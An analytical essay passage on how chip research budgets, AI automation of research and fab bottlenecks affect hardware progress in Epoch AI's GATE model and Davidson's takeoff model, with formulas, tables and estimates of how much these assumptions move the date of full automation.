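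The difference also matters if a boom ends early. Suppose the industry spends ten times as much for four years and then returns to its old budget. With λ = 0.14, the surge adds the equivalent of 1.5 ordinary years of research, whether or not there is a delay. With λ = 0.089, it adds only 0.9 years. An investor facing a long delay would see no return during the four years and might conclude that the money was wasted.

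Delays can also distort estimates of λ. If an economist compares each year's research with the same year's progress, but research takes four years to produce results, spending will seem to have little effect. Some of the low estimates that Sequeira and Neves collected may reflect this mistake, and a model that combined such an estimate with an explicit delay would count the delay twice. The chess estimate is less affected because a successful change can enter Stockfish soon after it is tested.

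### What recent budgets can test

Research budgets have risen quickly at some chip companies since the AI boom began. The table compares the figures *GATE* uses for 2022 with those in the companies' annual reports for 2024. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its figures are for the years that ended in January 2022 and January 2025.

| Company | GATE's figure for 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
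| Intel | $17.5 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Nvidia | $5.3 billion | $12.9 billion |
| AMD | $5.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| TSMC | $5.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| ASML | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Total | $37 billion | $47 billion |

Together the five companies spent 28 percent more, before adjusting for inflation. Nvidia accounts for about three quarters of the net increase, while Intel cut its budget. If the whole industry had increased its spending by 28 percent, the growth rate of hardware efficiency would rise from 27.5 to 28.5 percent a year under GATE's equation. With λ = 0.4 it would rise to 30.4 percent, and with λ = 1 to 35.2 percent.

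Measurements of AI chips cannot distinguish between the lower values of λ. The predictions for λ = 0.14 and λ = 0.4 differ by 2 percentage points, while Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold from 2023 to 2025 has a confidence interval about 20 points wide when converted to GATE's units. Companies had also designed many of those chips before the budgets rose. With a four-year delay, most of the effect of the 2024 budgets would appear around 2028.

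The budgets are more informative about pay. Nvidia reported 16,242 research staff in January 2022 and about 27,100 in January 2025, according to its annual reports. Staff grew 1.7-fold while research spending grew 2.5-fold, so staff grew about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent increase in spending. After adjusting for US inflation, the figure is closer to 0.7. Both figures are well above GATE's 0.35, and the second is near the value implied by Goolsbee's study.

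However, Nvidia's experience probably overstates how many researchers a general surge would attract, because a single company can hire from its competitors but a whole industry can't. Higher salaries also explain only part of the gap between spending and staff, since Nvidia also pays employees in shares, whose price rose steeply, and buys computers for its engineers. Comparing spending and staff across the whole industry, including universities and the companies that lost staff to Nvidia, would be a much better test of the 0.35. It would not test the 0.4, because counting researchers does not show how much of their work is duplicated.

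## Money, researchers or AI as the input to chip research

Chip companies cannot quickly hire ten times as many engineers, because engineers take years to train. If AI could do the engineers' work, a company could run more copies of a program instead. Better chips would make each copy cheaper, and the extra copies could help design still better chips. The GATE model leaves out this loop because money is its only input to chip research. The Full Takeoff Model and a later model by Davidson and three economists include it, so in both of them chip progress can speed up even if nobody raises the research budget.

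### Only dollars

In GATE, AI speeds up chip research only by making the world richer. If AI doubles world output and chip research keeps its share, the research budget doubles and the growth rate of hardware efficiency, H, rises by 10 percent.

*GATE* defends using money as the research input mainly as a simplification, since it avoids tracking how much research people and AI each do. Users who think human researchers will remain scarce can lower the duplication exponent, λ. The paper adds that money becomes a more relevant measure of research as AI replaces researchers.

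The last argument weakens once AI does the research, because the amount of work a dollar buys then depends on the price of computation, which falls in GATE's own projections. In the model, cheaper computation provides more "digital workers" to produce ordinary goods, but a $100 billion chip research budget buys no more research in 2040 than in 2025.

### People, equipment and AI

The Full Takeoff Model measures research input by the work of people, equipment and AI instead of by money. In the model, AI takes over more research tasks as the largest training run grows.

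Davidson explains the effect with an example in which AI automates half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour, and total output at least doubles. If AI then becomes so cheap that its half is practically free, output rises further, but the human half limits the gain. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, the gain lies between:

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

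The constant ρ is negative and measures how easily plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5, the second exponent is 3, so automating half of the tasks raises output between 2-fold and 8-fold. In GATE, an 8-fold increase in research input would require the world to spend $800 billion a year on chip research.

AI's contribution multiplies the human one. If companies double their own research effort and AI doubles the effectiveness of that effort, total input rises fourfold. Davidson also assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so AI might handle 40 percent of research tasks by the time it can handle 20 percent of tasks across the economy.

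Equipment performs a fixed share of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI, with no additional equipment, would raise hardware research about 100-fold. He puts the corresponding limit for world output at about 6-fold.

### When better chips speed up chip research

A simplified case shows when the loop makes progress accelerate. Suppose that AI does all chip research and that companies spend a fixed amount each year on the chips that run it. If software stays the same, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to H. Research input in GATE's equation is then proportional to H instead of being constant:

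growth rate of H = constant × H^(−φ) × H^λ = constant × H^(λ − φ)

Better chips make research harder through the fishing-out exponent, φ, and provide more researchers through λ. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than φ, or equivalently if the returns to research, r, are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the same condition for AI software, with β in place of φ.

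GATE's default exponents meet this condition, since 0.14 is larger than 0.0769. But because GATE does not contain the loop, its chip progress slows when spending is constant. A user could imitate the loop by setting φ to 0.0769 − 0.14, or −0.063, which is outside the range Epoch AI suggests.

The number of AI researchers would rise with a short delay, because companies replace their chips gradually. If they lose 30 percent of their chips each year and H grows by 27.5 percent, the average unit of computing capacity is about 1.7 years old.

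Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for whether automated research on a technology would accelerate. The returns to research are high enough if the technology has improved faster than the research behind it has grown. Chips pass this test easily, since GPU price-performance grew by 28 percent a year while cumulative research grew by about 5 percent.

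However, this test doesn't show how quickly progress would accelerate, which depends on the difference between λ and φ as well as their ratio. With a starting growth rate g, the solution to the equation is:

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − (λ − φ) × g × t)^(−1 / (λ − φ))

H becomes infinite after 1 / ((λ − φ) × g) years. Physical limits rule that out, but the number of years is a convenient measure of the loop's strength. The table starts from growth of 27.5 percent and assumes that AI has just taken over all chip research.

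| λ | φ | Returns, λ / φ | Growth rate after a tenfold gain in H | Years until H becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.0769 | 1.8 | 32% | 58 |
| 0.14 | 0.0269 | 5.2 | 36% | 32 |
| 0.40 | 0.0769 | 5.2 | 58% | 11 |
| 1.00 | 0.192 | 5.2 | 177% | 4.5 |

With GATE's defaults, the acceleration is hard to notice. Chips become 20 times as efficient in ten years, compared with 16 times under a fixed trend. The last three rows all have returns of 5.2, but their times range from 4.5 to 32 years.

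GATE's λ is probably too low for automated research. It includes a discount of 0.35 because extra money attracts few extra engineers, which wouldn't apply if companies could copy the researchers. Removing the discount gives λ = 0.4, as in the third row. That value comes from human volunteers, and nobody knows whether thousands of copies of one AI system would duplicate one another's work more or less than people do.

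### Software and hardware together

AI researchers also become cheaper when software improves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, put both kinds of progress into one system. They define the amount of AI labour as software quality times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. In any sector where AI does a share f of the tasks, effective labour is:

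effective labour = (human labour)^(1 − f) × (AI labour)^f

Software research, chip research and research in the rest of the economy each follow an equation like GATE's, but with effective labour as the input instead of money. Better software therefore provides more AI labour for chip research, and better chips provide more for software research. Higher output also pays for more chips.

Growth becomes explosive, meaning that output would become infinite in a finite time, if the loops are strong enough together. With rounded estimates of the returns, the condition is:

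0.5 × f(general research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5 × f(chip research) > 1

Chip research has by far the largest weight because its estimated returns are about 5, compared with roughly 1 for software and 0.3 for the general economy. Automating either just over 20 percent of chip research alone or about 13 percent of the tasks in all four areas would be enough.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The rounded condition helps explain why such a small share matters. Software research alone contributes 1, which is exactly the threshold, so the 0.33 from the 5 percent elsewhere takes the total past it. Chip research accounts for 0.25 of that 0.33.

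The 20 percent threshold depends on the formula for effective labour, which lets AI labour keep growing without becoming less useful relative to human labour. If AI does a fifth of the tasks, multiplying AI labour by 100,000 raises effective labour tenfold, even though people still do the other four fifths at their old pace. The 2025 equations for research also leave out laboratories, test wafers and factory time.

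### What AI cannot do

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, examines research in which unfinished tasks hold back the others. A laboratory with a fixed budget assigns each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Jones finds that a small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines account for 30 percent of the budget, for example, making them 1 percent better speeds up progress by 0.3 percent.

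Jones counts microscopes as well as AI among the machines, but the same reasoning applies to AI alone. Let s be the share of chip research spending that goes to running AI. A 1 percent gain in H then raises research input by only s percent, and the condition for acceleration becomes:

λ × s > φ, or s > 1 / r

AI would have to account for more than 19 percent of research spending if returns are 5.2, and more than 55 percent if they are 1.8, as in GATE. On a budget of $100 billion a year, these shares are $19 billion and $55 billion.

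The difficulty is that s falls as AI gets cheaper. Suppose AI does half of the research tasks at the same cost as people, so it receives half of the budget. If AI then becomes 100 times as cost-effective, the laboratory spends most of its money on the half that AI cannot do. With Davidson's best guess for ρ, AI's share of the budget drops to 18 percent, and the loop no longer accelerates even with returns of 5.2. More generally, if AI does a share x of the tasks and is c times as cost-effective as people, Jones's formula gives:

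s = x / (x + (1 − x) × c^(1/3))

The exponent of 1/3 corresponds to ρ = −0.5. The next table shows what share of chip research tasks AI must do for progress to accelerate.

| Cost-effectiveness of AI relative to people | Share of tasks needed, returns of 5.2 | Share of tasks needed, returns of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19% | 55% |
| 10 times | 34% | 72% |
| 100 times | 52% | 85% |
| 10,000 times | 84% | 96% |

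The loop therefore keeps accelerating only if AI learns new tasks quickly enough to offset its falling price. Davidson and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". In chip research, some of the last tasks to be automated would be physical. A faster processor does not make it cheaper or quicker to run a test wafer through a factory. If such runs limit the speed of research, improvements in H add almost nothing to research input, and fishing-out slows progress again.

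### Designing chips without making them

However, engineers do much of chip design on computers. They can simulate a new arrangement of circuits, check its logic and estimate its power use before a factory makes the chip. Cheaper computation makes these simulations cheaper, which strengthens the loop.

Design improvements account for roughly half of the doublings in speed from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 at the same numerical precision. AI could speed up design improvements considerably without changing the manufacturing process, although part of the past design gain came from one-time changes such as adding matrix units.

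An acceleration limited to design might also end early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" in which AI improves one part of a system until another part limits the whole. Suppose a chip spends half its time on arithmetic and half on fetching data, and never does both at once. Even if AI made the arithmetic instantaneous, the chip would finish only twice as fast.

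The evidence on AI in chip design is mixed, and little can be inferred from it about the overall pace of chip research. Google's engineers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human experts. Google has since used it for several generations of its TPU chips. But researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who tried to reproduce the method in 2023, found that older techniques often did better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped an important training step and used too little computing power.

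Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer code, reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. According to the paper, standard design software had independently found the same saving, so in this case the AI added little to the finished chip.

Nvidia researchers published a broader test in 2025, with 783 problems in writing and checking the code that describes a chip's circuits. The best models solved about a third of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. AI has become much better at programming since then, so the result probably understates what current systems can do. None of these studies measures how much AI speeds up improvements in H, or what share of research budgets goes to AI.

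### The loop near a ceiling

The acceleration condition also assumes that chips are far from their physical limits. GATE's damping function slows growth from the start, so the loop has to overcome it as well as fishing-out. Multiplying the loop's growth rate by the damping function changes the condition to:

λ − φ > 1 / ln(H-max / H)

With the default ceiling of 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, the right-hand side starts at 0.087, while GATE's exponents give 0.063 on the left-hand side. So even if AI did all chip research, progress under GATE's defaults would slow from the first year.

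With λ = 0.4, the left-hand side is 0.323, and progress accelerates until chips are within a factor of about 22 of the ceiling. Growth peaks at about 112 percent a year, or at 67 percent if the ceiling is 10^22, which is more consistent with 16-bit operations. Forecasters who expect a strong loop therefore need a better estimate of the ceiling than those who extrapolate present growth.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 65 percent chance that better chip technology alone would be enough to sustain accelerating progress, compared with 50 percent for software alone and about 80 percent for producing more chips. The high returns to chip research support ranking chip technology above software. However, chip research depends more on factories than software research does, and any acceleration would take longer to reach the chips people use.

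### What would show that the loop is working

Cunningham and colleagues propose a way to look for acceleration before it becomes obvious, but they apply it only to software. Their main model holds the supply of computation fixed. In an extended version, AI can raise a company's revenue or the world's output, which then pays for more chips, much as in GATE. They list a separate hardware research sector as future work.

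For software, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1. The second is the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The third is the increase in research effort from each point of capability, which must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent, for progress to accelerate.

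They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 percent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefits were close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the benefit per point is growing. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

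The same calculation gives a much lower threshold for chips. If spending stays constant, a rise in H increases the computation available for training AI, which should raise capability by the same 6.5 points. With returns of 5.2, each point would need to increase chip research effort by 1 / (5.2 × 6.5), or 3 percent. With GATE's returns of 1.8, the threshold is 8 percent.

A gain of 3 percent per point over the same 16 points would make chip research about 1.6 times as productive as in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers mostly write software, so it is not possible to tell from their fourfold estimate whether chip companies have reached that level. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of their research spending that goes to running AI models. The same figure from Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would show how far chip research is from the 19 to 55 percent that acceleration requires.

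## Dividing money between chip research, factories and chips

Money spent on chip research, whether people or AI systems do it, could instead build factories or buy chips already on sale. GATE calculates the division of spending that would be best for the world as a whole, while the Full Takeoff Model increases each kind of spending at a preset rate.

### The planner's problem

GATE's social planner divides each year's world output between consumption and four kinds of investment: ordinary capital (buildings and machines other than computers), computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner measures the well-being that a person gets from consumption c as:

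(c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

In *GATE*, η is 1.45 by default, so an extra dollar is worth only 37 percent as much to someone who is twice as rich. The planner also gives future well-being 5 percent less weight for each year of waiting. Together, these assumptions determine how heavily the planner discounts future money:

discount rate = 5% + 1.45 × growth rate of consumption per person

If consumption grows by 3 percent a year, the discount rate is 9.35 percent, and the planner will give up a dollar today only for at least $2.50 in ten years. If it grows by 20 percent a year, the discount rate is 34 percent and the planner requires about $30. Rapid growth makes the planner less willing to wait because people will soon be rich even without the investment.

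To find the best plan, a computer program starts with a guess for 160 years of decisions, with five free choices a year, and repeatedly adjusts all 800 numbers in whichever direction raises total well-being. Users see only the first 80 years. In the best plan, the last dollar spent on each of the five uses raises total well-being by the same amount, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving money between them.

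### Preset growth in the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model does not include such a comparison. In Davidson's best guess, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4 percent a year until AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, and by 17 percent a year afterwards. Total spending on hardware research cannot exceed 1 percent of world output. The people and equipment in software research grow by 20 percent a year before AI reaches the 6 percent threshold and by 25 percent a year afterwards. Once AI reaches that threshold, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of chips working on the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

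Davidson chose these rates by looking at other industries that suddenly faced huge demand. He considered American defence and space spending after the Second World War for research, and wartime munitions production and the time it takes to build a chip factory for chips. He thinks research spending might more than double immediately and then grow more slowly, but he is not sure the industry could use so much money productively.

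These rates are more cautious than those GATE recommends. If world output grew by 3 percent a year, spending on hardware research would take about 18 years to rise from $80 billion a year to the cap of 1 percent.

Davidson's growth rates also shift spending from research towards chips. Suppose the world starts by spending $100 billion a year on chip research and $200 billion on chips, as in GATE, and both grow at these rates for ten years. Research spending grows 5.5-fold and chip spending tenfold, so research falls from 33 to 21 percent of the total. The shift would be the same if research were twice or half as effective, because the budgets don't depend on the returns to research.

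### A simple rule for the research share

A buyer who wants as much computation as possible can work out a better division. Suppose the buyer has a yearly budget B and spends a share s of it on research and the rest on chips. If a 1 percent increase in research raises hardware efficiency, H, by e percent, then:

computation bought = (1 − s) × B × H, where H is proportional to (s × B)^e

Raising s improves the chips but leaves less money to buy them. The two effects balance when e / s equals 1 / (1 − s), which gives:

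best research share = e / (1 + e)

If e is 1, the buyer should split the money evenly. The total budget does not matter.

The best share for research is about 65 percent with GATE's long-run returns of 1.8. But research takes a long time to reach its full effect. In the earlier example, a tenfold research budget made chips 28 times as efficient after ten years instead of 12 times, which corresponds to an e of only 0.36. A buyer who needs the computation in ten years should therefore spend about 27 percent on research. The table repeats this calculation for other dates, using GATE's default exponents and no ceiling.

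| Years until the buyer needs the chips | Response of H to research, e | Best research share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 20 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 50% |
| No limit | 1.8 | 65% |

### Patience

Real buyers want computation every year, not only at one date, and they discount the later years. A second rule takes this into account. Suppose H is growing at a rate g. Increasing one year's research by 1 percent raises H by λ × g percent, or 0.0385 percent with GATE's defaults. The buyer can then get the same computation for 0.0385 percent less money in every later year. Fishing-out erodes this saving by φ × g, or about 2.1 percent a year, because better chips make the next improvement harder. Adding up the discounted savings gives the best ratio:

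research spending / chip spending = λ × g / (d + φ × g)

Here d is the discount rate minus the growth rate of chip spending. If d is zero, the ratio becomes λ / φ, and the best research share is again 65 percent. With GATE's discount rate of 9.35 percent and chip spending growing 3 percent a year, d is 6.35 percent and the best share falls to about 31 percent. If investors demand much faster repayment and d is 20 percent, the best share is 15 percent. A four-year delay before research pays off, as in the earlier example, would lower the best share from 31 percent to about 26 percent.

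The best share also depends on the disputed exponents, φ and λ. Lowering φ until the long-run returns reach 5.2 increases the share only from 31 to 35 percent, because most of the extra benefit arrives in the distant future. Using a λ of 0.4 to reach the same returns increases it to 57 percent.

The formula assumes steady growth in chip spending, so it understates the value of research just before a boom. If buyers will soon spend ten times as much on chips, an improvement made today will save them ten times as much money. A planner who foresees the boom should therefore pay for research first and buy most of the chips later, to the extent that the computation can wait.

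### The starting budgets

GATE starts with $100 billion a year for hardware research and $200 billion for computing hardware, so research gets a third of the total. Under the second rule, this division is best when d is about 5.6 percent, which is close to the planner's value in the example. For a buyer who needs chips in ten years, giving research a third yields only about 1 percent less computation than the best share, 27 percent. In the very long run, however, it yields 43 percent less than a share of 65 percent would.

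This agreement may be a coincidence, because the $200 billion is roughly what major AI companies invested in 2024, while the $100 billion covers research by the whole chip industry, including chips for phones and cars. That research spending is 18 percent of the industry's sales, which are about $550 billion a year.

The planner also pays for some research twice. It buys hardware at GATE's price for an H100, which includes Nvidia's profit and research spending, and then funds hardware research from a separate budget. Charging only the cost of making the chip would be more consistent and would make computation cheaper from the start.

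### A surcharge instead of factories

Neither of the two rules includes factories, and GATE has no separate stock of them either. It instead charges more for chips when the world buys them quickly. Let x be the computing capacity that the world adds in a year, as a share of the capacity it already has. The average price of new capacity, as a multiple of the price without any bottleneck, is then:

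price multiple = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

The exponent χ is 4 by default, and the timescale a is 2 years. For additions of 30 percent a year, the formula gives (1.6^4 − 1) / 2.4, or 2.3.

| Capacity added in a year | Average price multiple | Price multiple for the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

Epoch AI bases the timescale on a study of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. It chose the exponent by judgement, assuming that chip supply is considerably harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which GATE uses an exponent of 2. Users can choose any value from 3 to 5, which raises the price multiple for additions of 100 percent from 4.3 to 24.

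The surcharge is high even when computing capacity isn't growing. The world loses 30 percent of its computing hardware each year and has to add the same amount just to keep capacity constant. In GATE, this replacement hardware costs 2.3 times the normal price, although existing factories could presumably keep making the same number of chips without any bottleneck. Applying the surcharge only to growth beyond replacement would avoid this.

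GATE's starting values make the problem worse. The model starts with 10^28 FLOP per year for running AI, equal to about 330,000 H100s, while $200 billion would buy 6.7 million H100s at the normal price. If 10^28 is also the starting stock of hardware, the formula gives a price multiple of about 16, and the $200 billion adds only as much capacity as $13 billion would at the normal price. The mismatch arises because Epoch AI divided estimates of the world's total computing capacity by about ten, on the grounds that AI could not use all of it, but did not reduce the spending to match. With a starting stock of 10^29, the multiple would be 3.9.

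(The appendix to *GATE* also misdescribes the formula. It says that investing 100 percent of the current stock in a year, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, would lose about 70 percent of the money. By the paper's own equation, about 70 percent would be kept.)

A surcharge also cannot represent the lasting benefit of building a factory. Suppose chipmakers double their capacity during a boom and demand then falls back. The factories would still be there, so chips would probably become cheap, and a second boom a few years later would face fewer bottlenecks. In GATE, the surcharge depends only on current purchases and the current stock of computing hardware. A planner who expects a boom in five years can buy chips early but cannot build factories in advance. Epoch AI lists chip manufacturing capacity among the limits it would like to model explicitly.

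### Better chips and the surcharge

GATE's surcharge depends on growth in FLOP rather than in chips or wafers, so better chips trigger it too. If factories produce the same number of chips every year while each chip's efficiency improves at the usual 27.5 percent, computing capacity eventually grows at that rate. Including replacements, the world then adds 57.5 percent of existing capacity each year, and the price multiple is 4.4.

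Suppose the world is just maintaining its capacity when a new design doubles H at no extra cost. The same budget should then buy twice as much computation, but under GATE's formula it buys only 44 percent more in the first year, because the larger addition to capacity raises the surcharge.

This is partly realistic. Faster chips may need faster memory, better networks and more cooling, all of which take time to supply. A new manufacturing process also needs new equipment and sometimes a new factory. But chips that improve on the old ones through a better design for an existing process, or by using numbers with fewer bits, can be made on the same production line. For these improvements, the surcharge should depend on the number of wafers.

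Recent growth suggests that the surcharge is too steep. Computing capacity at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Including replacements, GATE's formula would give a price multiple of about 15 for that growth, but chip prices fell relative to performance when Blackwell chips arrived. Some of Nvidia's profit may be a surcharge for scarce chips, but the model's normal price already includes that profit.

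Whether the surcharge depends on FLOP or wafers also affects how much to spend on research. In GATE, doubling H and doubling the hardware budget have exactly the same effect on the capacity added, so the surcharge leaves both rules for the research share unchanged. If the surcharge depended on wafers, research would ease the bottleneck, because the world could buy fewer chips if they were better. At additions of 30 percent, the last chip costs 1.8 times the average price, so each 1 percent gain in H would save 1.8 percent of the chip bill. The best research share would rise from 31 to about 45 percent.

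### Why firms spend too little on research

The planner counts everyone's benefits from research, while a company counts only its own. If ASML develops a better machine for printing circuits, it earns money from selling the machine, but TSMC, Nvidia, AI companies and their customers also gain. Competitors learn from the design, and engineers take their knowledge to other firms. By contrast, a company that buys a chip gets nearly all of the computation it provides. Companies therefore tend to spend less on research than the planner would, both in total and relative to what they spend on chips.

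GATE represents this with an optional research wedge, ξ, which makes the planner underestimate the returns to research. The default is 8, and users can set it from 2 to 20. The appendix gives no source for these numbers. The program finds the plan that would be best if the planner's estimate were correct, then calculates what would happen under that plan with the true returns. It doesn't revise the plan when progress is faster than the planner expected, because recalculating it every year would take too much computing time.

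The strength of the wedge is unclear because the paper describes it in two ways. In one, the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ξ. In the other, the planner sees only 1/ξ of the spending. These are very different when λ is small. Dividing the spending by 8 reduces its apparent effect on the growth of H only by a factor of 8^0.14, or about 25 percent. In the second rule, with d at 6.35 percent, this lowers the best research share from 31 to 25 percent, while dividing the returns by 8 lowers it to 5 percent.

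The printed equation leaves out a division by ξ. Taken literally, it would make an extra dollar of research look six times as effective, the opposite of what Epoch AI intends. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that the wedge lowers the benefits of research to society, not just the share that investors expect to receive, and calls this version "quite conservative". That conflicts with the appendix, where the second step uses the true returns. Readers who rely on the wedge may want to check how the program applies it.

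### Why rivalry could push spending too high

Competition can also lead companies to spend too much on research. A firm that launches a slightly better chip may take most of a rival's sales. The firm counts all of those sales as a return on its research, but the world gains only the small improvement. Two firms racing to finish the same design may each spend almost as much as the winner earns, although one project would have been enough.

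Duplicated work has a similar effect. When λ is below 1, each additional project makes other projects less productive, and the firm funding it has no reason to consider that loss. If a small firm expects the industry's average progress per dollar, it overestimates the benefit of its extra spending by a factor of 1 / λ. With GATE's λ of 0.14, this factor is about 7, which would almost cancel a wedge of 8. But λ is that low partly because of higher pay rather than duplicated work. With the exponent of 0.4 for duplication alone, the factor is 2.5. A firm that received an eighth of the benefits would then invest as if research were worth only about a third of its true value.

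Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) compared the benefits of shared knowledge with the losses to rivals in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. They separated firms that work on similar technologies, which can learn from one another, from firms that sell similar products, which can take one another's customers. Among American companies, the benefits were larger than the losses, and the return to society was at least twice the private return. This is evidence of some underinvestment in research, although a ratio of two is at the bottom of GATE's range.

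During an AI boom, companies or governments that believe the first to develop advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage may pay far more for chips than the computation is worth to the world. GATE cannot represent this because it has one planner and no competitors. Such a race would probably raise spending on chips more than spending on long-term research, since chips bought today help a company immediately, while better chips in ten years would also help its rivals.

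### Twenty trillion dollars a year

By default, GATE puts roughly 20 percent of world output into AI, far more than the world spends now. The launch page of *GATE* says investment in computing hardware and related facilities may alone exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the current level. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion and compares it with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have promised for their Stargate data centres over four years. The recommended amount is about 200 times Stargate's annual spending.

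The planner chooses these sums despite the steep surcharge. For very large purchases, computation in the formula rises with only the fourth root of spending, so buying twice as much computation costs 16 times as much. Raising hardware spending from $200 billion to $11 trillion, a tenth of world output, would buy only three to four times as much computation in the first year.

Even this can be worthwhile if full automation is valuable enough. Suppose world output grows by 3 percent a year and reaches $200 trillion in 20 years, when full automation doubles it. Bringing full automation forward by one year adds $200 trillion of output. At GATE's discount rate this is worth $31 trillion today, or about $18 trillion after allowing for the lower value of extra money to richer people. A planner who is certain of the result would pay about a sixth of today's output to get full automation a year sooner.

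Real investors have no such certainty, but adding uncertainty to GATE does not solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* says that over a fifth of yearly output would go into AI even when the planner is unsure how much work AI can automate. The planner considers several possible futures, which all follow the same path until automation stops. In all but one, it stops before it is complete. The planner therefore does not account for the risk that the next stage of automation will need more computation than expected. This makes early investments look safer than they would to a real company, which may partly explain why investment stays so high.

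Critics have questioned both the recommended investment and the resulting growth. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics* doubted GATE's default projection that the world economy would grow 23 percent in 2027. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praises its treatment of physical limits and the difference between hardware and software. But he warns against treating the planner's choices as a prediction of what markets will do, and suggests adding taxes, subsidies and other reasons why private and social returns differ.

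Epoch AI accepts that the model's default growth is far too aggressive, but also thinks the result suggests that the world may be investing much too little in AI. It worries that adding more and more bottlenecks could simply force the model to produce a more believable result. That concern is fair, but the research wedge is not arbitrary, because economists have good evidence that companies receive only part of the benefits of research. Even so, the wedge is off by default.

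A version of GATE with competing firms would also produce interest rates, which forecasters could compare with real ones. In a simple market version of the model, the interest rate would equal the planner's discount rate. If investors expected consumption per person to grow by 20 percent a year, they would demand a return of about 34 percent a year after inflation to lend money, whereas long-term American government bonds paid around 2 percent in 2025. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use similar reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* to argue that investors do not expect such growth soon. Investors may be wrong, but as long as they expect slower growth, they will spend far less than GATE's planner would.

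## How far these assumptions move the automation date

Forecasters care about chip research mainly because it could change the date when AI can do essentially all work. Plausible changes to the hardware assumptions usually move that date by months, whereas assumptions about how much computation full automation requires can move it by a decade or more.

### Four orders of magnitude in eight years

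Davidson begins with a model simple enough to check by hand. His best guess is that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute to do all cognitive tasks as it needs to do 20 percent of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He estimates that human investment alone, with no help from AI, would increase the effective compute of the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year:

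4 / 0.5 = 8 years

The speed is an average. The rate starts at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, while companies can still devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to a single training run, and falls to about 0.4 once they can no longer increase that share.

GATE's starting growth rate for hardware efficiency, 27.5 percent a year, equals 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or about a quarter of Davidson's average speed. If chips stopped improving and nothing else changed, the speed would fall to 0.38 orders of magnitude a year and the crossing would take 10.5 years. If chips improved twice as fast, the speed would rise to 0.62 and the crossing would take 6.5 years.

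This calculation mixes two models by putting GATE's hardware growth into Davidson's average speed. It also holds spending and software progress fixed, although both would probably respond to a change in chip prices. Finally, it covers only the period in which AI goes from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, but chips also affect how soon AI reaches the first 20 percent.

Even so, the calculation can be used to convert differences in compute into years. At half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold difference in effective compute moves the date by two years, and a twofold difference moves it by about seven months. Davidson's full simulations give nearly the same rate. When he lowers the median requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moves from 2043 to 2034, or 1.9 years per order of magnitude. In his best-guess runs, raising the requirement from 10^33 to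 10^39 FLOP delays full automation by 12 years, or two years per order of magnitude, although he also widens the gap between partial and full automation.

### Chip assumptions in months

The conversion rate turns the hardware assumptions from earlier sections into changes in the automation date. The table is for a forecast in which full automation is about ten years away. The comparison case uses GATE's default exponents, constant research spending and no ceiling, which together make chips 12 times as efficient in ten years.

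| Change in assumptions | Ten-year gain | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend of 27.5% a year | 16-fold | 3 months earlier |
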